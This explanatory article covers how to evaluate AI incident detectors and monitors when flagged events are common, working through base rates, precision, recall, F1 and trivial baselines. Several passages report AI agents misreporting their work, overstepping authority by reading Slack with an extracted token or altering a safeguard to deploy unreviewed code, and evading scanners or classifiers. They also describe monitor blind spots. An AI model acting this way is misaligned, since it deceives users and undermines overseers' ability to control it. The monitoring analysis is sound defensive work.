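# Evaluating AI incident detectors when the flagged events are common: skill scores, base rates and recall reporting

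## What AI incident detectors flag and how their results are counted

An AI incident detector is a program that marks a piece of an AI system's activity as containing a failure or misbehaviour. It may be a fixed rule, a trained classifier, or a judge, which is a second language model that reads a record of the activity and returns a verdict. Most of the detectors discussed here monitor AI agents, which are language models that use tools to edit files, run commands or change a customer's booking, sometimes for hours without a person following each step. The output is usually a yes or a no, sometimes with a severity grade. Developers use it to block an action, to choose which sessions a person should read, or to publish a rate of misbehaviour for a new model. All of these uses depend on how often the detector is right, which is harder to measure than it looks when failures are common.

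The word "incident" suggests harm, and formal definitions require it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines an agent incident as an event involving the use of an agent that directly or indirectly causes harm. It also cites the OECD, whose list of harms includes injury, disrupted infrastructure, rights violations and damage to property. The OECD uses a separate term, "hazard", for something that could plausibly lead to an incident. Detectors flag more than these definitions cover, and much of what they flag wastes at most a few minutes of someone's time. A neutral term, also used in weather forecasting, is "event", meaning whatever the detector is built to find.

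### Where detectors run

Some detectors act while the agent is still working. A live gate checks each action before it takes effect. For instance, the classifier in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* blocks commands that go beyond what the user authorised. Because a gate judges actions one at a time, it can miss a series of acceptable actions that add up to something the user would have refused. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that got round a security scanner in steps that each looked tolerable. OpenAI then built a monitor that reviews the whole session as it unfolds and can pause it and alert the user. *Wink*, by Nanda, Khan and colleagues at Meta (2026), uses a gentler intervention. Its detector inspects the session at a fixed interval of steps, running in parallel with the agent to avoid slowing it down. When it finds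 a misbehaviour, it inserts a corrective instruction that the agent reads before its next step.

Other detectors examine finished work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that takes a coding agent's report and the record of everything the agent did beforehand. It picks out the checkable claims in the report, compares each with the record, and returns a verdict of faithful or unfaithful with the evidence attached. It isn't given the user's later complaints, because they would reveal the answer.

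In a test suite, researchers can set things up so that they know more about what happened than any live monitor does. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review sets of files and used the tool records to work out which files had actually reached the agent. Their judge receives that list and the agent's final answer, so it has the fairly narrow task of deciding whether the answer admits the gap in coverage, doesn't mention it, or claims a complete review. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, likewise checks agents' closing claims against the state of a database. For example, an airline agent might announce a refund that the database does not contain.

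The setting largely determines the unit of counting, the item that gets a yes or a no. The unit is an action for the live gate, a report for Yang and colleagues, and a whole session for a session monitor. The setting also determines which activity is never scored and so cannot lower the detector's score. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that METR, an evaluation organisation, found that Anthropic's internal monitoring missed calls to subagents, the helper agents to which a main agent delegates work. It also notes that OpenAI's monitors did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations from which its models attacked the company Hugging Face.

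### Frequent minor failures and rare serious ones

A very common failure of coding agents is claiming that unfinished or broken work is done. Yang and colleagues describe a user who reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added set-up code and said the tables would now exist, but when the user restarted the server, the same errors appeared because the new routine was discarding every database instruction. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 real sessions, describes a developer who asked for an item-by-item check. The agent answered that 10 of 10 tasks were in place, and the developer's next message contained a runtime error about a missing column.

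Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of 435 sampled work reports (37.24%). In a separate set of cases, where the agent conceded after a user challenged it, resolving the problem took a modest amount of work, on average 4.3 further user turns and under 13 minutes of recorded working time. Running out of time does not seem to be the main cause. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build on their own earlier code, only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit. The agents typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed.

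Small oversteps of authority form another large group. Nanda and colleagues ran classifiers over about 42,800 sessions from Meta's production traffic and flagged 6.62% of them for unrequested changes, such as edits to unrelated files. OpenAI's account of its long-running model describes an agent that opened a nested session with a permissive setting it did not need, which OpenAI judged to be low severity. Some lapses are omissions. In the tests of *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), the most common fault was failing to read a necessary file or misreading it, which occurred in 21.67% to 33.33% of code-generation cases and in up to 98.50% of cases that involved interaction with the system.

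Agents also give misleading accounts of what they have read, for example by claiming to have reviewed a file that they never opened. Smyth and colleagues used a lenient standard, counting a file as touched if even one line unique to it reached the agent. Agents still left at least one requested file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final answer either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. Together, these rates imply a misleading answer in about 55% of all runs. Test suites often favor cases likely to cause problems, so this rate may not carry over to ordinary use, but it shows that detectors may have to handle events that occur in more than half of the units.

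In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), serious flags were much rarer than minor ones. A monitor graded the model's behaviour from 0 to 4 on 54,218 simulated coding tasks that OpenAI reconstructed from its employees' past work. It flagged 13.62% of tasks at severity 1 or 2, typically for overstated confidence or success, and 34 tasks (0.063%) at severity 3 or above, or roughly 217 minor flags for each serious one. OpenAI defines severity 3 as misaligned behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to. In one such case, the model was debugging duplicate notifications when it extracted a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it altered a safeguard so it could try to deploy unreviewed code to production.

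Anthropic reports a similarly low figure for its model Claude Opus 5, which tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to reach a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored internally. The two companies' percentages aren't directly comparable because a completion is a smaller unit than a task. Both also count what a monitor flagged, which may differ from what happened.

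### The two-by-two table

Scoring a detector requires a second judgement of every unit, called the reference label, which is treated as correct. In the study by Yang and colleagues, one author labelled each report against the session record and another verified the label. Comparing each unit's label with the detector's flag places the unit in one of four cells.

A hypothetical detector checks 1,000 agent sessions, 700 of which contain a failure. It flags 800 sessions, and 600 of those contain a failure.

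| | Session contains a failure | Session contains no failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flags it | 600 hits | 200 false alarms | 800 |
| Detector passes it | 100 misses | 100 correct passes | 200 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

A glossary from NOAA, the US weather and oceans agency, labels the four cells of the contingency table A to D and calls them hits, false alarms, misses and correct rejections. Machine-learning papers call the same cells true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives.

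The table's margins give the base rate and the flag rate. The base rate (p) is the share of sessions that contain a failure, here 700 of 1,000, or 70%. The flag rate (q) is the share that the detector flags, here 80%. Published "prevalence" figures are often flag rates. Nanda and colleagues report that misbehaviour occurs in about 29% of sessions, but that figure counts the 12,499 sessions their classifiers flagged. They required the classifiers to have a precision of at least 80%, meaning that at least four in five flags should be correct. If that held in production, at least about 10,000 of the flagged sessions contained real misbehaviour. Precision does not measure how many unflagged sessions also contained misbehaviour.

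*Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that at least one component of its system flagged 55 of 107 sessions, while the component that checks execution flagged only 6. The paper concludes that monitoring execution alone would miss 89% of problem sessions (49 of 55). The arithmetic is correct, but it counts every flagged session as a problem and every unflagged one as sound.

Five measures come from the four cells, and detector reports tend to quote some selection of them.

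| Measure | Definition | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of sessions with a failure that the detector flags | 600 / 700 | 86% |
| Precision | Share of flagged sessions that contain a failure | 600 / 800 | 75% |
| False positive rate | Share of sessions without a failure that the detector flags | 200 / 300 | 67% |
| Accuracy | Share of all sessions on which detector and label agree | (600 + 100) / 1,000 | 70% |
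| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 600 / (2 × 600 + 200 + 100) | 0.80 |

Recall divides by the column total for sessions with a failure, and the false positive rate divides by the column total for sessions without one. Precision divides by the row total for flagged sessions, which can include both kinds, so it depends on how common failures are in the sample.

F1 = 2PR / (P + R) is an average of precision (P) and recall (R) that stays close to the lower of the two. In cell counts, it equals 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses). Correct passes are not in the formula, so if the detector had also correctly passed 100,000 more sound sessions, its F1 would still be 0.80. Some authors therefore report macro-F1, which is the average of two F1 scores, one with "failure" as the event and one with "no failure" as the event. In the example, the second score is 2 × 100 / (2 ×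 100 + 100 + 200) = 0.40, so macro-F1 is 0.60. The 93.06% that Yang and colleagues report for their detector is a macro-F1, so it is not directly comparable with an ordinary F1.

Recall measures the share of events a detector catches, but not how often it fires when no event has occurred. *Cadence* (2026) describes a trial of a rule-based monitor on a coding agent that failed 152 of 300 programming tasks. If each failed task counts as an event, the monitor caught 117 of 152, a recall of 77%. In the 35 failures it missed, the agent had edited the wrong place, written faulty logic or repaired only part of the problem, none of which shows up as an odd sequence of actions. Whether 77% is a good result depends on how often the monitor also fired on the 148 tasks that the agent solved. It would be useful if it fired on 20 of them, but if it fired on 120, it would have flagged successes about as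 often as failures.

The names of these measures are also confusing, especially "hit rate". JMA, Japan's weather agency, defines it as hits divided by observed events. METplus' *Appendix C Verification Measures*, from the manual of a forecast-checking software package, lists it as another name for probability of detection. In meteorology, hit rate therefore means recall, and the invented detector has a hit rate of 86%. In common speech, a person's hit rate is the share of their calls that proved correct. For the detector, that share would be 75% if only flags count as calls, and 70% if passes count too. Training slides from the University Corporation for Atmospheric Research (2018) also call precision "fraction of hits", which is easy to confuse with "hit rate".

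False alarms have the same problem. The false alarm ratio divides them by all flags (200 of 800, or 25%). The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, divides them by all sound sessions and is 67% here. JMA notes that some users instead divide by the total number of cases, which gives 20%. Stating the fraction in words or numbers avoids the confusion.

### Respectable figures and common events

The familiar warning about detector scores concerns rare events. Suppose one session in 1,000 contains a failure, and a detector finds it but also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999. It raises about ten false alarms for its one hit, so its precision is about 9%. The detector looks poor even though it is capable, and the people reviewing its flags notice the problem within a day because nearly every session they open is harmless.

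Common events cause the opposite problem, which is much easier to overlook. Reviewers who open the invented detector's flags find a real failure three times out of four, so they have little reason to complain. But seven in ten sessions contain a failure, so reviewers who opened sessions at random would find one almost as often. A recall of 86%, a precision of 75% and an F1 of 0.80 would look respectable in most results tables. The false positive rate of 67% should concern a reader, but it too has no baseline for comparison. These figures do not yet establish that the detector can tell a failed session from a sound one.

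## How the base rate is set and what happens when it changes

In the invented table, 700 of 1,000 sessions contain a failure. This 70% base rate depends partly on how often the agent fails and partly on the evaluator's decision to count sessions. If the evaluator had counted actions or days instead, the same failures would have given a different base rate, and the same detector would have had different recall, precision and F1.

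### The unit of counting

Suppose that 2% of an agent's actions contain a failure, that failures are independent, and that each session has 60 actions. Each action is free of failure with probability 0.98, so all 60 are free of failure with probability 0.98^60, or about 30%. The other 70% of sessions contain at least one failure, so the base rate rises from 2% to about 70% when the unit being counted changes from an action to a session.

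False alarms add up in the same way. A detector that wrongly flags 0.4% of sound actions has about a 21% chance (1 − 0.996^60) of flagging something in a 60-action session with no failures. Recall usually rises as well, because a failed session can give the detector several chances to raise a flag. If the detector flags half of the failed actions, its errors are also independent, and one flag anywhere counts as a flag on the session, the two ways of counting give these results:

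| | Counted by action | Counted by session |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 2% | 70% |
| Recall | 50% | 72% |
| False positive rate | 0.4% | 21% |
| Precision | 72% | 89% |
| F1 | 0.59 | 0.79 |

The agent, the detector and the flags are identical in both columns, so an evaluator could raise the F1 from 0.59 to 0.79 just by regrouping. Some of the extra recall is also spurious, because in about 7% of the failed sessions the detector misses every real failure and flags only sound actions, yet the session counts as a hit.

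Failures in the same session are often not independent. An agent that misreads its task early on may repeat the mistake for the rest of the session. In 1,000 sessions of 60 actions each, a 2% failure rate means 1,200 failed actions. If the failures are independent, they affect about 700 sessions, for a session base rate of about 70%. If they come in groups of six, with no more than one group per session, they affect 200 sessions, and the base rate is 20%. It could be as low as 2%, if every action fails in 20 sessions, or as high as 100%, if every session has at least one failure. An evaluator therefore can't reliably estimate the rate per session from the rate per action without knowing how failures cluster.

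A detector's mistakes can cluster too. If it misreads a harmless command, it will probably flag that command each time the agent uses it. The false alarms are then concentrated in a few sessions, and the session false positive rate stays well below 21%. Misses can also cluster. If a detector cannot recognise a certain kind of failure, it is no more likely to catch that failure when it occurs ten times in a session than when it occurs once. Labelling whole sessions and scoring the detector on them is therefore safer than converting figures measured on actions.

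The session base rate also depends on session length. If each action independently has a 2% chance of failure, about 18% of 10-action sessions contain a failure, compared with 98% of 200-action sessions. The base rate therefore rises when a developer's agents take on longer tasks, even if they are no more error-prone at each step. Comparisons between models or quarters should report typical session length alongside the rate.

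The choice of unit should depend mainly on what someone will do with a flag. A live gate blocks single actions, so its evaluator should count actions. If a person reads the whole session after a flag, the session is the natural unit. If that person looks only at the flagged step, the evaluator should count a hit only when the flag lands on the failure. Units larger than a session soon become useless. A product with 1,000 sessions a day, 70% of which fail, will have a failure every day, so a flag on the whole day would add no information.

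### Precision at a different base rate

Once the evaluator has fixed the unit, the base rate can still differ between products, models and test sets. A short calculation gives the effect on precision. Of N units, pN contain the event, and the detector flags recall × pN of them. The other (1 − p)N units are sound, and the detector wrongly flags false positive rate × (1 − p)N of those. Precision is the first number of flags divided by the sum of both, and N cancels:

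precision = p × recall / (p × recall + (1 − p) × false positive rate)

This is Bayes' rule applied to a detector. The results below are for 1,000 sessions, with the invented detector's recall (86%) and false positive rate (67%) held fixed and only the base rate changing.

| Base rate | Sessions flagged | Flagged sessions with a failure | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 838 | 771 | 92% | 0.89 |
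| 70% | 800 | 600 | 75% | 0.80 |
| 50% | 762 | 429 | 56% | 0.68 |
| 20% | 705 | 171 | 24% | 0.38 |
| 5% | 676 | 43 | 6% | 0.12 |

If a team moved this detector from an agent that fails in 70% of sessions to one that fails in 5%, its precision would fall from 75% to about 6%, even though the detector would be no worse. A team could also raise the F1 to 0.89 by running the detector on a less reliable agent.

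The same formula is easier to work with in odds, which are the number of units with the event for each unit without it. The odds among flagged units equal the odds among all units multiplied by the ratio of recall to false positive rate. For the invented detector, that ratio is only 1.29. At a base rate of 70%, a flag raises the odds of a failure from 2.3 to 3 failed sessions for each sound one. At 5%, it raises them from one failed session for every 19 sound ones to about one for every 15.

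A medical example shows the effect of a better ratio. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* considers a suspected fracture of the scaphoid, a wrist bone, with a 5% probability before the scan. The CT scan has a recall of 85%, almost the same as the invented detector's, but a lower false positive rate, 25%. A positive scan raises the probability of a fracture to about 15%, compared with 6% for the detector at the same base rate, but most patients with a positive scan still have no fracture.

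When failures are common, a large change in a detector's false positive rate, the share of sound sessions it flags, makes only a modest difference to its precision. Halving the invented detector's false positive rate would nearly double its precision at a 5% base rate, from 6% to 12%, but would raise it only from 75% to 86% at a 70% base rate.

### When a valid test does worse than the base rate

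Psychologists faced this problem long before anyone monitored AI agents. In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) discussed tests that clinicians used to classify patients and predict their outcomes. They argued that an efficient test must produce more correct decisions than the clinician could make from the base rates alone. They complained that reports "virtually never" gave the base rates, so readers couldn't check whether most published tests met this standard. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, they also noticed colleagues treating a sign's sensitivity as its predictive accuracy, which is the same mistake as treating a detector's recall as its precision.

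A test can carry real information and still fail Meehl and Rosen's requirement. Vrieze, in *Base Rates and Bayes’ Theorem*, a set of teaching slides, writes accuracy, the share of correct decisions, in terms of the base rate:

accuracy = p × recall + (1 − p) × (1 − false positive rate)

The alternative is to ignore the test and always bet on the more common outcome. That bet is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger.

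If fewer than half of the units contain the event, a detector is right more often than a bet that none do only when its hits outnumber its false alarms, so its precision has to exceed 50%. If more than half contain the event, it is right more often than a bet that all do only when its correct passes outnumber its misses. At a 70% base rate, the invented detector has 100 correct passes and 100 misses, so it is right exactly as often as a bet that every session failed.

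*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict misconduct before it happens, includes an example with a low base rate. Of 100 user queries, 8 are malicious, and a detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%. It catches about 7 of the malicious queries and wrongly flags about 9 of the 92 harmless ones, so only 44% of its flags are right. Its overall accuracy is 90%, compared with 92% for assuming that every query is harmless. By the rule above, this detector is more accurate than always guessing the more common class only while the base rate stays between 10% and 90%.

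A test can still be useful when always guessing "harmless" is more accurate. Accuracy treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, but a hospital or a security team may accept several false alarms to avoid one miss. Always guessing "harmless" also catches no malicious queries. Meehl and Rosen's comparison is useful because readers can't judge whether 90% accuracy is an achievement until they know what accuracy the base rate alone would give.

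Stefan Axelsson applied the base-rate argument to intrusion detection, the search for break-ins in computer records, in 2000. The choice of unit makes the problem severe in that field, because a monitor may have to judge individual log records, almost all of them innocent. Suppose that one record in 100,000 belongs to an attack. Even if a detector catches every one of them, half of its flags will be right only if it wrongly flags about one innocent record in 100,000, a rate as low as the base rate.

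### Test sets with a chosen mix

At a 2% base rate, an evaluator has to label about 10,000 randomly chosen units to find 200 events. Many researchers avoid this labeling by building a test set with roughly equal numbers of good and bad cases, often writing the bad ones themselves. This is reasonable for measuring recall and the false positive rate, since neither depends on the proportions of good and bad cases. Precision and F1 do, so they partly reflect the mix that the researchers chose.

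The remedy is to measure recall and the false positive rate on the test set, estimate the base rate in deployment separately, and calculate precision from all three. *PreAct-Bench* does this for 1,000 short action sequences, arranged in pairs with the same task, where only one agent has a hidden unethical aim. GPT-5-mini wrote the sequences, which cover academia, law, cybersecurity, politics and daily life. A monitor reads only the steps before the first openly unethical one and predicts whether the sequence will end badly.

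On the balanced test, Gemma3-27B and GPT-5.4 had similar average F1 scores, 0.839 and 0.815. (The smallest model scored 0.667 in every domain, which is what a model would get on a balanced set by flagging everything.) At an 8% base rate, however, only 34.9% of Gemma3-27B's flags would be right, compared with 100% of GPT-5.4's. Gemma3-27B missed 13.9% of the unethical sequences, and GPT-5.4 missed 30.8%. The benchmark's criteria for an informative monitor were a miss rate of at most 25% and a precision of at least 70% at the 8% base rate, and no model tested met both.

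GPT-5.4's 100% precision means that it raised no false alarms in the test. If half of the 1,000 sequences are ethical, zero false alarms in 500 is still compatible with a true false positive rate of about 0.6%, which would put precision nearer 91% at an 8% base rate. The 8% is a stand-in based on the rough share of user queries to deployed models that are malicious, and the authors acknowledge that model misbehaviour may have a different rate. A different base rate could change precision considerably. Gemma3-27B's results imply a false positive rate of about 14%. With the same recall and false positive rate, its precision would be nearly 80% at a base rate of 37%, the share of coding reports in which Yang and colleagues found an unfaithful claim.

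*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) applies the method to tools that look for fabricated references in scientific papers. Its benchmark has 2,526 bibliography entries. The valid ones come from DBLP, a database of computer science publications, and the false ones include altered real entries, entries invented by language models and fabricated citations from published papers. About 54% of the entries in the main development set are false, but the authors assume that only about 2% of references in conference submissions are. In the table below, the first three columns of figures are their measurements on the development set, and the last two are calculated with the precision formula.

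| Verifier | Recall | False positive rate | F1 | Precision at 54% | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 0.63 | 92% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% | 0.89 | 87% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | 0.77 | 71% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 0.73 | 61% | 3% |

At a 2% base rate, Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest precision of any independent verifier in the study, but about five in six of its flags would still be false accusations. On the development set, where more than half of the entries are false, it has a lower F1 than DeepSeek-V3.2, even though DeepSeek flags 70% of genuine references. With so many false entries, DeepSeek's high recall raises its F1 and its false alarms lower it only a little. At a 2% base rate the order reverses, with F1 scores of about 0.24 for Gemini and 0.05 for DeepSeek.

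The detector with the highest precision may still not be the best choice. Among 10,000 references with 200 false ones, Gemini 2.5 Pro would find about 95 of the false ones and raise 490 false alarms, while Claude Opus 4.7 would find about 181 and raise roughly 1,500. That is about 12 more false alarms for each of the 86 additional finds, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how long a check takes and how many reviewers the conference has. Kim and colleagues also tested their own tool, which reached a precision of about one in four, but they developed it alongside the benchmark and treat its result as an upper bound.

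Both the base rate and the ranking of detectors depend on what counts as an event. A reference to a real paper that names the wrong conference is inaccurate, but conferences have not agreed on whether it is a hallucination. When Kim and colleagues counted flags on such references as false accusations, their simple rule-based tool overtook the version that passes uncertain cases to a language model. An evaluator who recalculates precision for a deployment base rate therefore has to make sure that the base rate and the test labels use the same definition of an event.

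### When recall and the false positive rate change too

Restating precision in this way assumes that recall and the false positive rate are the same in deployment as on the test set. Both are averages over easy and hard cases, so a different mix of cases can change them even if the detector stays the same. Suppose that 500 of the 700 failures in the invented table are blatant and 200 are subtle, and that the detector catches 96% of the blatant ones and 60% of the subtle ones. That gives the 600 hits in the table. If another product has the same base rate but 200 blatant failures and 500 subtle ones, the detector will catch 492 of 700, and its recall will be 70% instead of 86%.

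*PreAct-Bench* includes a harder version of its task with the same base rate. When monitors saw only the first 40% of the steps they had previously been given, Gemma3-27B's average F1 dropped from 0.839 to about 0.26. Monitors also did worse on sequences whose individual steps looked more innocent. In deployment, difficulty and the base rate may well change together. A better agent might make fewer blatant mistakes, which would lower the base rate and make subtle failures a larger share of those that remain.

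Good cases can also become harder to classify. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41.1% of genuine references in the main *HALLMARK* set, where genuine papers date mostly from 2021 to 2023, and 75.9% in a separate set with genuine papers from 2024 and 2025. Most of the language models with earlier training cutoffs tended to treat unfamiliar papers as fabricated. Even if GPT-5.1's recall stayed at 84%, this change alone would reduce its precision at a 2% base rate from 4% to 2.2%, barely above the 2% expected from picking references at random.

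A detector's false positive rate may also be less stable than a published figure suggests. Kim and colleagues found that rewording the prompt changed a model's false positive rate by 10 to 37 percentage points, although the ranking of the models barely changed. Claude Opus 4.7's false positive rate on the same development set was 7.2% in May 2026 and 15.4% in September. They attribute this difference to changes in the hosted service. A benchmark's ranking of models may therefore be more stable than the precision calculated from its results.

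Once the detector is running, reviewers can check the calculation with little work by confirming or rejecting a random sample of its flags. If the calculated precision is 16% and reviewers confirm only 5% of the sample, at least one of the three inputs is wrong for that deployment. They can't tell which one from the sample alone, because a lower base rate, a lower recall and a higher false positive rate all reduce precision. To find out, they also have to label some of the units that the detector did not flag.

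## What a detector that reads nothing would score

A rule that flags all 1,000 sessions in the invented table would catch all 700 failures without reading any of them. It would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 70% and an F1 of 0.82, compared with the detector's F1 of 0.80. An evaluator can quickly calculate these scores from the base rate and the flag rate, and should do so before reporting anything about the detector.

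### Formulas for trivial detectors

A trivial detector is a rule that ignores the content of what it judges. It can flag everything, flag nothing or flag a random share of the units. With p for the base rate and q for the flag rate, these rules have the following expected scores:

| | Flag everything | Flag nothing | Flag at random at rate q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0 | q |
| False positive rate | 1 | 0 | q |
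| Precision | p | undefined | p |
| Accuracy | p | 1 − p | pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) |
| F1 | 2p / (1 + p) | 0 | 2pq / (p + q) |

Random flagging selects failed and sound sessions at the same rate, so recall and the false positive rate both equal q. The flagged sessions are a random sample of all sessions, so a share p of them contain a failure, and precision equals p. Substituting these values for precision (P) and recall (R) in 2PR / (P + R) gives the F1 formulas.

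For the invented table, where p is 70% and q is 80%, the comparison looks like this:

| | Invented detector | Flag everything | Flag 80% at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 86% | 100% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 67% | 100% | 80% |
| Precision | 75% | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% | 62% |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

The last column is the most useful comparison because the random rule raises as many flags as the detector. Flagging 800 sessions at random would produce 560 hits on average. The detector has 600, so reading the sessions added 40. Luck is unlikely to explain the gain, because randomly reassigning the 800 flags would give between 548 and 572 hits about 95% of the time. The detector does better than chance, but only slightly. In a test of 100 sessions with the same proportions, the gain would be only 4 hits, which random flagging sometimes produces.

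A detector that flags at random gets a higher F1 the more it flags, so the baseline to beat is the F1 from flagging everything. That baseline is 0.04 at a base rate of 2%, 0.67 at 50% and 0.95 at 90%.

Many detectors score each session and flag those above a threshold the user chooses. Evaluators often summarise such a detector with a precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the threshold changes. If the scores are random, precision stays near the base rate p at every threshold, so the area under the curve is about p. An area of 0.75 would be excellent at a base rate of 2% and barely better than chance at 70%.

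Another common summary, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen failed session gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting as half. Its chance level is 0.5 at every base rate.

### Finley's tornado forecasts

Meteorologists had this argument in 1884. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, describes how Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps had begun forecasting tornadoes twice a day for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. Over three months he made 2,803 forecasts:

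| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6% of the time. Two months after he published his results, G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that a forecaster who always said "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time, without studying any weather records. Gilbert called it a "serious fallacy" to treat forecasts of "tornado" and "no tornado" as equally difficult when tornadoes were so rare.

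Finley's forecasts were still informative. If he had issued his 100 tornado forecasts at random, about two would have been correct, but 28 were. He predicted 55% of the tornadoes while forecasting one on fewer than 4% of occasions. Gilbert accounted for chance by subtracting the hits expected from random forecasts, and several skill scores still in use developed from that idea.

For Finley's tornado forecasts, the rule to beat is flagging nothing, whereas for the invented detector it is flagging everything. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, adds that some of Finley's districts had 100% accuracy for all three months. A district can achieve that by having no tornadoes and no tornado forecasts.

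### Agents that fail nine times in ten

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, made the same comparison for monitors of AI agents. Their test data, SILENT-Bench, come from τ-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated airline or retail customer and the final state of a database determines whether it succeeded. In the main set, an agent running the small model Llama-3.1-8B failed in 596 of 660 runs, a base rate of 90%. Most of these failures were omissions in which the agent stopped early, often by handing the customer to a human, and the system reported no error.

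A second language model, Mistral-Small-24B, read each transcript and scored how likely the run was to have failed, from 0 to 100. It gave 640 runs a score of 100 and the other 20 a score of 0. All 64 successful runs were among the 640, so the 20 runs that scored 0 had all failed. Counting a score of 100 as a flag gives a recall of 97%, a precision of 90% and an F1 of 0.93, which is lower than the F1 of 0.95 from flagging all 660 runs without reading them.

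Naagarajan and Streif then asked the judge for a yes or a no and used the probability it assigned to "failed" as its score, which can separate runs even if every verdict is the same. The verdict was "failed" for 99% of runs. The scores had an AUROC of 0.433, with a 95% interval from 0.358 to 0.501, so they ranked the runs no better than chance and possibly worse. On average, the judge assigned successful runs a slightly higher probability of failure (95.5%) than failed ones (93.7%).

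That result came from one judge with one prompt, but Advani found much the same in a wider test on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. He asked five judge models, with five prompting strategies, to separate runs in which the agent falsely claimed success from runs that had succeeded. The best combination had an AUROC of 0.64. Giving that judge the full task specification didn't help (0.632). The judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had completed the task. Naagarajan and Streif suggest that the transcript often doesn't show whether the run succeeded, because a successful run can end with the same polite hand-off as a failed one. A judge that could inspect the database might do much better.

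Simple counts did better than the judge. The table gives the AUROC of several signals on the 660 runs. The last two signals compare each run with successful runs, using either the text of the agent's messages or its activations, which are the model's internal numerical states as it decides what to do.

| Signal | All runs | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's probability of failure | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 |
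| Transcript length | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Difference in text | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| Difference in activations | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |

Failed airline runs were longer because the agent kept trying before it gave up, while failed retail runs were slightly shorter. Naagarajan and Streif also rebuilt two published types of anomaly detector, one that looks for repeated actions (AUROC 0.670) and one that looks for unusual sequences of tools (AUROC 0.619). Both did worse than counting steps.

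The activations were the best signal, but their margin depends on the baseline. Naagarajan and Streif had planned to compare them with transcript length, and the activations beat it by 0.147. Step count is a stronger baseline, and on airline runs it came within 0.014 of the activations. In seven further tests on mathematics and finance questions, activations had a higher AUROC than transcript length in four, tied in one and did worse in two. On runs without any tool error, the AUROC of the activations fell to 0.624. There is good evidence that activations add something on the customer-service tasks, but not that they always beat a length count.

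A detector can also be informative and have a much lower F1 than flagging everything. On a smaller set of 165 runs with 144 failures, the activation detector caught 80 failures and wrongly flagged only 2 of the 21 successes. Its F1 was 0.71, compared with 0.93 for flagging every run. The threshold was cautious, and the missed failures greatly lowered F1. With only 82 flags, the detector could have reached a recall of at most 57%, and it reached 56%. An evaluator should therefore check a detector's false positive rate before dismissing it for having a lower F1 than flagging everything.

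### Always naming the last step

Some monitors also name the step at which a run went wrong. Trivial rules can do well at this too. On three of the SILENT-Bench test sets, a rule that always names the last step was right for 67%, 88% and 96% of the failed runs, more often than any method that Naagarajan and Streif tried. On two sets with other agents, the same rule was right for only 15% and 41%.

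Most of this success comes from how the labels were made. Naagarajan and Streif replayed each run and looked for the earliest action after which the correct final state could no longer be reached. In the main set, only 66 of the 596 failures had such an action. In the rest, the agent had simply stopped, so by convention the label marked the point where it gave up, which is usually the end. In one set, 14 of the 34 failed runs also had only one step, so any rule would pick the right one. When they kept only 38 failures with a confirmed decisive step, the best position rule was right 44% of the time, about the same as a random guess (43%).

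The convention also made judges look worse than they were. One judge matched the label in 41% of failures, in a set where the last-step rule matched it in 88%. Once the prompt stated that giving up counted as the decisive step, the judge matched 85%. It had mostly looked for an earlier cause, which is arguably what a developer would want to know.

To correct for position, Naagarajan and Streif propose a procedure that needs only the labelled steps that a benchmark already publishes:

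1. Score the rules that always name the first, middle or last step, along with a random guess, which has a 1/n chance of being right in a run of n steps.
2. Choose the best rule on a random half of the runs and measure its accuracy on the other half. Repeat this over many random splits so that the rule does not benefit from having been chosen on the test data.
3. Subtract the rule's accuracy from the method's, and report the difference with an uncertainty interval and a significance test.
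4. If there are several methods or test sets, adjust the significance tests for their number, because some would otherwise pass by luck.

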